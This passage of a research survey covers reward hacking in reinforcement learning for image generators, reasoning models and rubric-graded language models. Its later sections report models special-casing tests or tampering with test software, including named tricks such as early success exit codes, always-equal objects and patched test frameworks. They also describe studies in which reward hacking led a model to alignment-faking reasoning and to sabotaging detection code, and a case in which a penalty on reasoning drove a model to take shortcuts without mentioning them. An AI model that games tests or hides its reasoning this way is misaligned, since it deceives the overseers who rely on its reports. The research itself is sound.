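To find out why training didn't remove these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators had judged only one to be free of artifacts. A reward model earned a point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give 50%.

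| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

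The low scores have two causes. The aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture more often than not, so training on it could encourage artifacts. GDino was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where it gave different scores, but it tied on the other 143. A detector that finds a tennis racket gives the same score whether the racket is straight or bent, so training on that score doesn't favor the straight one.

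### A grader for artifacts

Hong and colleagues created ArtifactReward themselves. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the answer "no". The team used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. The improved question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style. Any overlap between those pictures and the test pairs would make the 80% figure too high.

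The effect on training is better evidence. The team added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o rates pictures for realism and other qualities. The table gives the realism ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an earlier recipe that combines four rewards.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
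|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. On the smaller model, every existing reward improved realism when used alone, even though the images contained malformed objects. On the larger model, HPS and GDino each lowered realism when used alone. Hong and colleagues see reward hacking under every reward, but *Correlated Proxies* defines it more narrowly, requiring the true reward to fall below its starting value. With GPT-4o's realism rating as the true reward, only the HPS and GDino runs on the larger model would count as hacking.

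The extra grader is a 7-billion-parameter model that has to process every picture during training, and adding it usually lowered aesthetic ratings. With HPS on the smaller model, they fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less saturated. Both of the study's benchmarks also use models as judges, and these may miss some of the same errors as the grader.

### The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO

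Many newer image generators use flow matching, where a network predicts the direction from noise to picture and the sampler follows it. Only the starting noise is random, so the steps have no usable probabilities and sampling produces no variations along the way. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added fresh noise at every step and corrected the direction to compensate, so that the overall distribution of pictures stayed the same at each stage. It also used 10 steps per picture during training and kept the usual 40 for normal use. The 10-step pictures were visibly worse, but GRPO depends only on how pictures in a group compare, and training ran more than four times faster.

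Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three kinds of reward. The first used a detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, following the GenEval benchmark. If the prompt asked for four giraffes and the picture had three, the counting reward was 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The second compared the writing in a picture with the text the prompt asked for. The third was PickScore. They trained the model on each reward with and without a KL penalty, and used separate prompts to measure image quality (with a model called DeQA) and ImageReward. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

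| Reward | KL penalty | Trained score, before and after | Image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (GenEval) | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects (GenEval) | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

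When the reward was for objects or text, the penalty prevented most of the loss in quality and barely lowered the trained score. When the reward was PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the measures of quality. But the penalty was still useful, because without it the pictures converged on a single style and different starting noise produced nearly identical results.

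The object training used prompts asking for two to four objects, but it also raised the model's accuracy on prompts asking for five or six, from 13% to 48%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for text. Training with the penalty took longer, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, had less success with the penalty when they trained a similar model for 1,000 iterations. PickScore reached 21.84 with the penalty and 22.82 without it, and text accuracy reached 0.80 instead of 0.91. They found that a large penalty held the reward down and a small one did not prevent hacking. Their penalised runs may also have been too short, since Flow-GRPO's needed extra time to catch up.

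### Is the policy gradient necessary?

In Black and colleagues' tests, DDPO scored higher than reward-weighted training on small files, large files and beauty, for the same number of scored pictures. They suggested that this may be because reward-weighted training uses the ordinary denoising loss, which is related to a bound on the picture's log-probability and not to its exact value. Another possible reason was that it drew 10,000 pictures per round, while DDPO drew 256 and so always trained on fresh ones. Smaller rounds helped reward-weighted training up to a point, but it still scored lower than DDPO. Flow-GRPO also beat reward-weighted training, though in that comparison reward-weighted training updated its source of pictures only every 40 steps.

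Later results weaken the first reason. DAV, whose final step is ordinary maximum likelihood, beat DDPO on all three measures in Lee and colleagues' table. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a method called AWM that keeps the loss from the generator's original training and multiplies it by each picture's advantage. AWM matched or exceeded Flow-GRPO's results and trained 24 times faster. The paper also reports a systematic comparison in which the approximate bound worked much better than exact step probabilities.

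What reward-weighted training lacked may have been negative weights, which AWM gets from its advantages.

### Anchoring to pictures

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to its own earlier version, flaws included. Data-regularized Diffusion RL (DDRL), which Liu, He and Li also describe, keeps it close to a set of real pictures instead. It adds the divergence KL(p_data‖p) to the training loss, where p_data is the distribution of the real pictures. This can be written as

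KL(p_data‖p) = −(average of log p(x) over real pictures) + constant

so minimising it is maximum likelihood training on those pictures. DDRL is therefore close to what Paulus and colleagues did with summaries in 2017, and to InstructGPT's mixing in of GPT-3's original training text. The developers tested it with more than a million hours of GPU time and 10,000 human evaluations, and concluded that real data is critical for preventing reward hacking at large scale. The method needs a suitable collection of pictures throughout training, which a KL penalty does not. If those pictures lack something the reward is meant to encourage, the two parts of the loss will pull in different directions.

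Mao and colleagues used pictures to correct the reward itself. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore and a set of good reference pictures. Whenever the generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign of hacking and retrain part of PickScore to tell the two sets apart. SeqGAN's discriminator uses the same idea, but PickScore has already been trained on human preferences. A fixed rule, such as the check on written text, cannot be retrained, so they supplemented it with a reward for similarity to a reference picture.

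Twelve evaluators compared images from Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO on 100 prompts per reward. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70% of the time when both methods trained on PickScore, and its aesthetics 85.3% of the time when both were rewarded for written text. The two methods scored almost the same on the rewards they were trained on. But the Flow-GRPO models in these comparisons apparently had no KL penalty, since the paper lists a penalised version separately. The result therefore doesn't show that an adversarial reward is better than a well-tuned penalty. Training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original model.

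In another version, the team dropped PickScore and trained a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, to recognise the reference pictures. Evaluators preferred this version's aesthetics to the original model's in 72.4% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 from rewarding text directly.

Adversarial training requires reference pictures and a second network, a classifier, that has to improve along with the generator. With DINO, the classifier took ten training steps for each step of the generator. The references also limit what the reward can measure. Mao and colleagues made theirs with another generator, Qwen-Image, so their reward partly measured resemblance to its output. When they used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime.

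### Rewards inside the diffusion model

Most of these generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end. A vision-language judge needs pixels, so each score requires decoding the latent as well as running another large model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent directly. It consists of most of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium plus a small scoring network, and was trained on about 800,000 human comparisons.

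Diffusion models learn from noisy pictures, so DiNa-LRM adds noise to a picture before scoring it. Because noise hides differences between pictures, the training formula treats preferences as less certain at higher noise levels. Scores were most accurate at intermediate levels. Across four test sets, DiNa-LRM agreed with human choices 71.5% of the time, or 72.5% when it combined three noise levels. The best vision-language judge, HPSv3, reached 74.8%.

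With that small loss of accuracy, training needed 51% less peak memory, and computing the reward took 71% less work. In a run of 150 steps, PickScore, which was not part of the reward, rose along with the trained score. Longer runs led to unrequested objects and drifting style. The reward model also depends on the latent format of one family of generators, and it may miss flaws visible only in the pixels.

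## Reasoning models trained on answers that can be checked

Generators can learn to exploit mistakes made by preference models and picture graders, which are themselves neural networks. For some tasks, whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a simple program can check it instead. For example, the program can check whether a model's answer to 17 × 24 is 408, or whether a sorting program the model wrote sorts lists correctly. Researchers call the checking program a verifier, and training on its results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is the usual way to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

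### What a program can check

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer. The model can write any intermediate steps before putting its answer in a marked place, such as a box. A program extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 matches 1/2, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

For code, the verifier runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Any program that passes earns the reward, however it works, and nobody has to write a reference solution.

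A proof checker such as Lean needs only the statement of a theorem. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. This checks the reasoning, whereas the other two verifiers check only the result. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

Suppose a dataset contains the question "17 × 24" and the answer 408, but no working. An ordinary next-token loss can only make "408" more likely right after the question, which trains the model to answer without working. Somebody would have to write the working before the model could learn it by imitation. With a reward, the model writes its own working, and training makes the attempts that end in 408 more likely.

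### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how far training on checkable answers could go without worked examples. They started from the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained only on web pages and e-books. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

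Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, and GRPO turned the rewards into updates. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward was based on matching final answers to the correct ones or running test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between one pair of markers, as instructed, so that a program could separate it from the answer.

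The team did not use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks. They had found that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them took a lot of computing power and complicated the process. They also left mathematical proofs out of their training questions because the correctness of a proof was hard to check.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses contribute very little.

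The model's starting score helps explain why the method worked without supervised examples. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each training question, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues' untrained translation models had almost no successes to reinforce.

The answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Nobody had supplied examples of this behavior for the reward training, but the base model's training data probably contained some. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages in that data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models.

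### Language mixing and the final DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither part of the reward discouraged this. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a third term, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The new term slightly lowered the model's performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text.

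DeepSeek-R1 also had supervised training. The team first trained it on thousands of worked answers, most of them correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten in a more natural style. They then ran reward training on reasoning tasks, supervised training on a wider range of tasks, and a second round of reward training that also used preference models. The table shows the model's scores at these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge answers to general requests.

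| Test | R1-Zero | Worked answers | Reasoning rewards | Wider supervised training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model trained on worked answers followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was far worse at mathematics, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. Reward training recovered most of the loss on AIME, though the final model never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese competition. The last round raised the AlpacaEval score most, but some of that gain may reflect similar preferences in training and evaluation, since a language model judges AlpacaEval and the round's preference model had also learned from a language model's judgments. The team used preference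 rewards only for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

By late 2026, reasoning models had advanced far beyond school competition problems and could prove conjectures that had been open for decades. Their results don't show how much of this ability came from verifiable rewards and how much came from the rest of their training.

### Better odds or new ability

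Reward training clearly makes right answers more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on one attempt, pass@1, rises from 3.5% to 45%. But pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the original model would almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model would solve only A.

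Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on an easier set, MATH500.

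| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and steadily reduced pass@256.

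On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another group had trained with rewards solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, one of which the original had missed.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the working behind rare successes. The base model solved 25 of the grade-school problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, but for 24 of them it reached the right answer through sound reasoning at least once. The team also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers on two AIME problems. They conclude that the base model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve.

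The tilted distribution supports part of this conclusion, because it only reweights outputs that the reference model could already produce. But it doesn't explain the losses. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the tilt raises the chance of success on every problem where that chance is strictly between 0 and 1, so pass@256 should rise or stay level. The losses must come from the training process, which samples only a few answers to each question and updates one network shared by all the questions. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. However, their β was 0.001, so small that the penalty hardly affects the optimum.

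Supervised training raised the limit on which problems a model could solve when the targets came from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. This required a much larger model that could already solve the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly from rewards.

### Problems that only the trained model solved

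Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling total can hide gains on individual problems. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 70 of the 265 at least once.

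After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them. It could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could, so the total number solved fell.

Some of these changes are noise. If a problem is equally hard for both models and they solve it once between them, the success has a 50% chance of coming from the trained model. If they solve it five times, the chance that all five successes come from the trained model is 3%. Of the 70 newly solved problems, the trained model solved 43 just once and only 3 at least five times. Of the 152 lost problems, the original model had solved 32 at least five times. The evidence that the trained model lost problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gained new ones.

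Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues on problems the model can already solve. They sampled eight answers per training problem. If one in eight is right, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. Further training on that problem therefore cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more alike. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

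As a test, the team updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO would give these answers advantages of zero, so the team gave each one a fixed penalty instead. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on both test sets they examined. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried, some of which may be right.

In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) looked for a task where the base model had no success. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, pictures of small mazes. The model had to list the moves from start to goal, and its answer had to match the known path exactly. They trained it on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five moves. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved with 1 attempt and with 1,024.

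| Moves in path | Original, 1 attempt | Original, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1 attempt | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 32 | 27.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 17 | 29.9 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original model solved no mazes of five or more moves, even with 512 attempts. The trained model solved every five-move maze at least once, and it solved some mazes longer than any it had trained on.

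Two details complicate the comparison. The reward gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, so the known path served as a kind of worked solution. The original model did worse than chance. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences of five moves, so a program choosing moves at random would have about a 63% chance of solving a given five-move maze at least once in 1,024 attempts. The original model must have been making some systematic error, perhaps writing paths that were too short. Training corrected that error, which may not amount to learning a new kind of spatial reasoning.

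The team also trained a model by imitation on the same mazes and tested both models on real maps. The reward-trained model planned shorter routes on all nine kinds of map. On hiking trails, its routes averaged 1.47 times the shortest possible length, compared with 1.90 for the imitation-trained model and 2.29 for the original.

### How small improvements add up

Training can make a solution common even if the model has never sampled it, provided the model sometimes gets the individual steps right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the model solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If training on simpler problems raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time.

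With ten steps, the chance of success rises from about 6 in a million to nearly 3%. In 256 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the original model would almost certainly fail every time.

One study trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, whose rules the models could not have memorised, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. The models got worse at some problems, including single operations, because training maximises the average reward and can weaken one skill while improving another.

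Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, while Yue and colleagues might say that the model already had all the necessary steps. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "new" means. A language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts researchers allow the original model.

The outcome may also depend on how long training lasts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, describe two stages. Their analysis uses the score from which a model computes each option's probability. In simplified form, that score changes at a rate proportional to

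p (r − average reward)

where p is the option's current probability and r is its reward. Suppose a model has three approaches to a problem. It uses the first 70% of the time and always fails, the second 29% of the time and succeeds half the time, and the third 1% of the time and always succeeds. The average reward is 0.155. The second approach's score then rises about twelve times as fast as the third's, simply because the model uses it so much more often. This is the first stage, in which the model concentrates on what already works fairly well.

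Later, the first approach has disappeared, and the model uses the second 99% of the time and the third 1%. The average reward is now 0.505, slightly more than the second approach earns, so the second approach's score starts to fall while the third's rises. In this second stage, training can expand what the model solves, but only if the model samples the third approach. At 1%, that approach appears in about 8% of groups of eight answers. If the first stage reduces it to one in a million, the second stage may never begin.

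Yao and colleagues suggest training only on answers that score below average, to slow the early concentration. They report that this improved the model's results and kept most of its original variety. The account fits Chen and colleagues' success with problems the model had failed, but fits less well with their finding that 20 passes were worse than 2, unless those runs were still in the first stage.

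### A study that found only sharpening

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for signs of a new ability in the internal activity of 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They inserted mistakes into the model's correct solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from that activity. If training had improved the model's grasp of errors, the mistakes should have been easier to detect in later versions.

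Detection of one type of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and detection of the other two types was just as stable. Classifiers could tell early versions of the model from late ones at the token where it gave its final answer, with a score of 0.93, but hardly at all during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that reward training changed which answers the model gave but not its internal representation of mistakes.

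The range of problems the model could solve did not shrink. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or about three more problems out of 128. The earliest version examined had already undergone 200 steps of reward training, so the study could have missed a change at the start. The study also looked for one kind of internal change on a task the model could nearly always solve within 256 attempts, which left little room for new ability to appear.

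The largest model in any of these studies had 32 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion or fewer. Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted up to 450 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. The results show that reward training can either reduce or extend the range of problems a small model solves, but they do not set a limit on what much larger models could solve with far more training.

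### Passing the tests without solving the task

A verifier can be exact and still be only a proxy for the intended task. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest prime factor of a number, and the tests use 15, 28 and 97. A program that returns the stored answers 5, 7 and 97 for those inputs passes every test without computing anything, which programmers call special-casing. A model that works as an agent with access to files may also be able to edit the tests or the software that runs them.

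Better tests prevent some of this. To prepare worked answers in code, Guo and colleagues collected competition problems and had a language model write programs that generated varied and difficult test inputs. They removed tests that known correct solutions failed and kept the ones that caught known wrong solutions. They used hidden tests for reward training on competition problems. A model cannot special-case inputs it cannot see, but hiding them doesn't help if the model can change how the tests run.

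Rewarding only the final answer has a different weakness, because a correct guess receives the same reward as a full solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a geometry problem whose solution requires a parallel line and two angles. The model wrote only "40", which happened to be right, and received the full reward. GRPO increases the effect of such guesses on training because it gives extra weight to a lone success in a group.

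In that study, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained most from training problems of medium difficulty and least from problems that the original model had failed all eight times. Leaving out the hard problems gave better results than using the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues found that training only on failed problems helped, but they skipped a problem whenever one of its eight answers was right, so their method never rewarded a lucky guess.

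### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on tests. The researchers told a language model about several ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One ends the test program early with the exit code that signals success. Another returns an object that the programming language treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeds. A third alters the testing software so that it reports every test as passed.

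The team then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these tricks would work. At about the point when the model learned to use the tricks, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

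The coding reward did not require sabotage. The habit spread because one network produces all of the model's behaviour. For the same reason, Black and colleagues' image generator learned to draw a dolphin on a bike from its successes with other prompts. Later training on human preferences, using ordinary chat prompts, made the model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still exploited them almost every time, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to associate itself with other kinds of misconduct, and that permission breaks this association.

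The 12% and 50% figures show that a flaw in a coding reward can affect much more than code. They don't measure how often ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the team chose vulnerable tasks and described the tricks in advance.

### Rewarding results or reasoning

A reward based only on the result can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess, or a program that solves the problem from one that special-cases the tests. One obvious response is to grade each step of the reasoning too. The grader could then reward sound steps in a failed solution and penalise unsound steps in a successful one, whereas basic GRPO gives every step in a solution the same advantage.

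Outside formal proofs, the grader of the reasoning usually has to be another neural network, with the weaknesses that made DeepSeek avoid one. DeepSeek-R1's training still applied some rewards to the reasoning. The language term counted words in it, and the reward model for harmlessness scored both the reasoning and the answer. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, because the team wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

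Interference can also make the reasoning less informative. Developers read a model's reasoning to check for shortcuts, which often appear there explicitly. If training penalises mentioning a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google described an accidental test of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

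## Language models trained on rubrics graded by another model

No program can check medical advice or a summary of recent research, because many answers are acceptable. A reward model trained on human comparisons can score such answers, but it gives a single number without reasons. Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets.

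### From principles to rubrics

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its written principles, such as harmlessness and honesty, apply to every prompt. A language model judges answers by these principles, and its judgments replace human labels. Later methods used more specific criteria. By 2024, researchers were using written safety rules directly as rewards, and in 2025 others wrote a separate checklist for each instruction.

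*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) described the version now in common use, in which each prompt has its own weighted criteria and the reward combines the grading model's judgments on them. Checking an answer against a stored reference is a special case, with a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the reference.

### A worked example

Suppose a parent writes that her four-year-old swallowed a button battery ten minutes ago and seems fine. The rubric has four criteria, and the generator writes two answers.

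| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department now | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Says not to make the child vomit | 2 | Met | Met |
| Explains that the battery can burn the gullet | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 2 | Not met | Met |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. Answer A is two sentences long. Answer B is a well-informed page, but it advises watching the child overnight, which could kill her. Both earn 6/10, so GRPO would treat them as equally good.

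The grader might also be lenient. If answer B says to seek help when symptoms appear, a careless grader could count this as meeting the first criterion and give the answer full marks.

A third answer could truly meet all four criteria and still be poor. It might put the emergency instruction after a page about types of battery, and suggest a meal first, although the child may need an anaesthetic. The rubric has no criteria for length, order or bad advice. Rubrics can include mistakes to avoid, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

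### Criteria credited but not met

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of lenient graders and incomplete rubrics separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria, but its marks were not used in training. On the model's answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

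Every 25 steps, the team calculated the fraction of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The medical models showed the same difference on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. False credits grew at about the same rate during training of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

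The team sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the grader assumed something not stated in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave in its runs and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, and a constant error rate in the panel would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's false credits kept growing.

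Running three expensive graders throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require graders. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to give the same answers without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

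In these tests, the model scored 0.75 with the panel before any training when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, the best score was 0.38, reached after training with GPT-4o-mini.

### Criteria that leave out what matters

For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel also compared its answers with the original model's. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three graders preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

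| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

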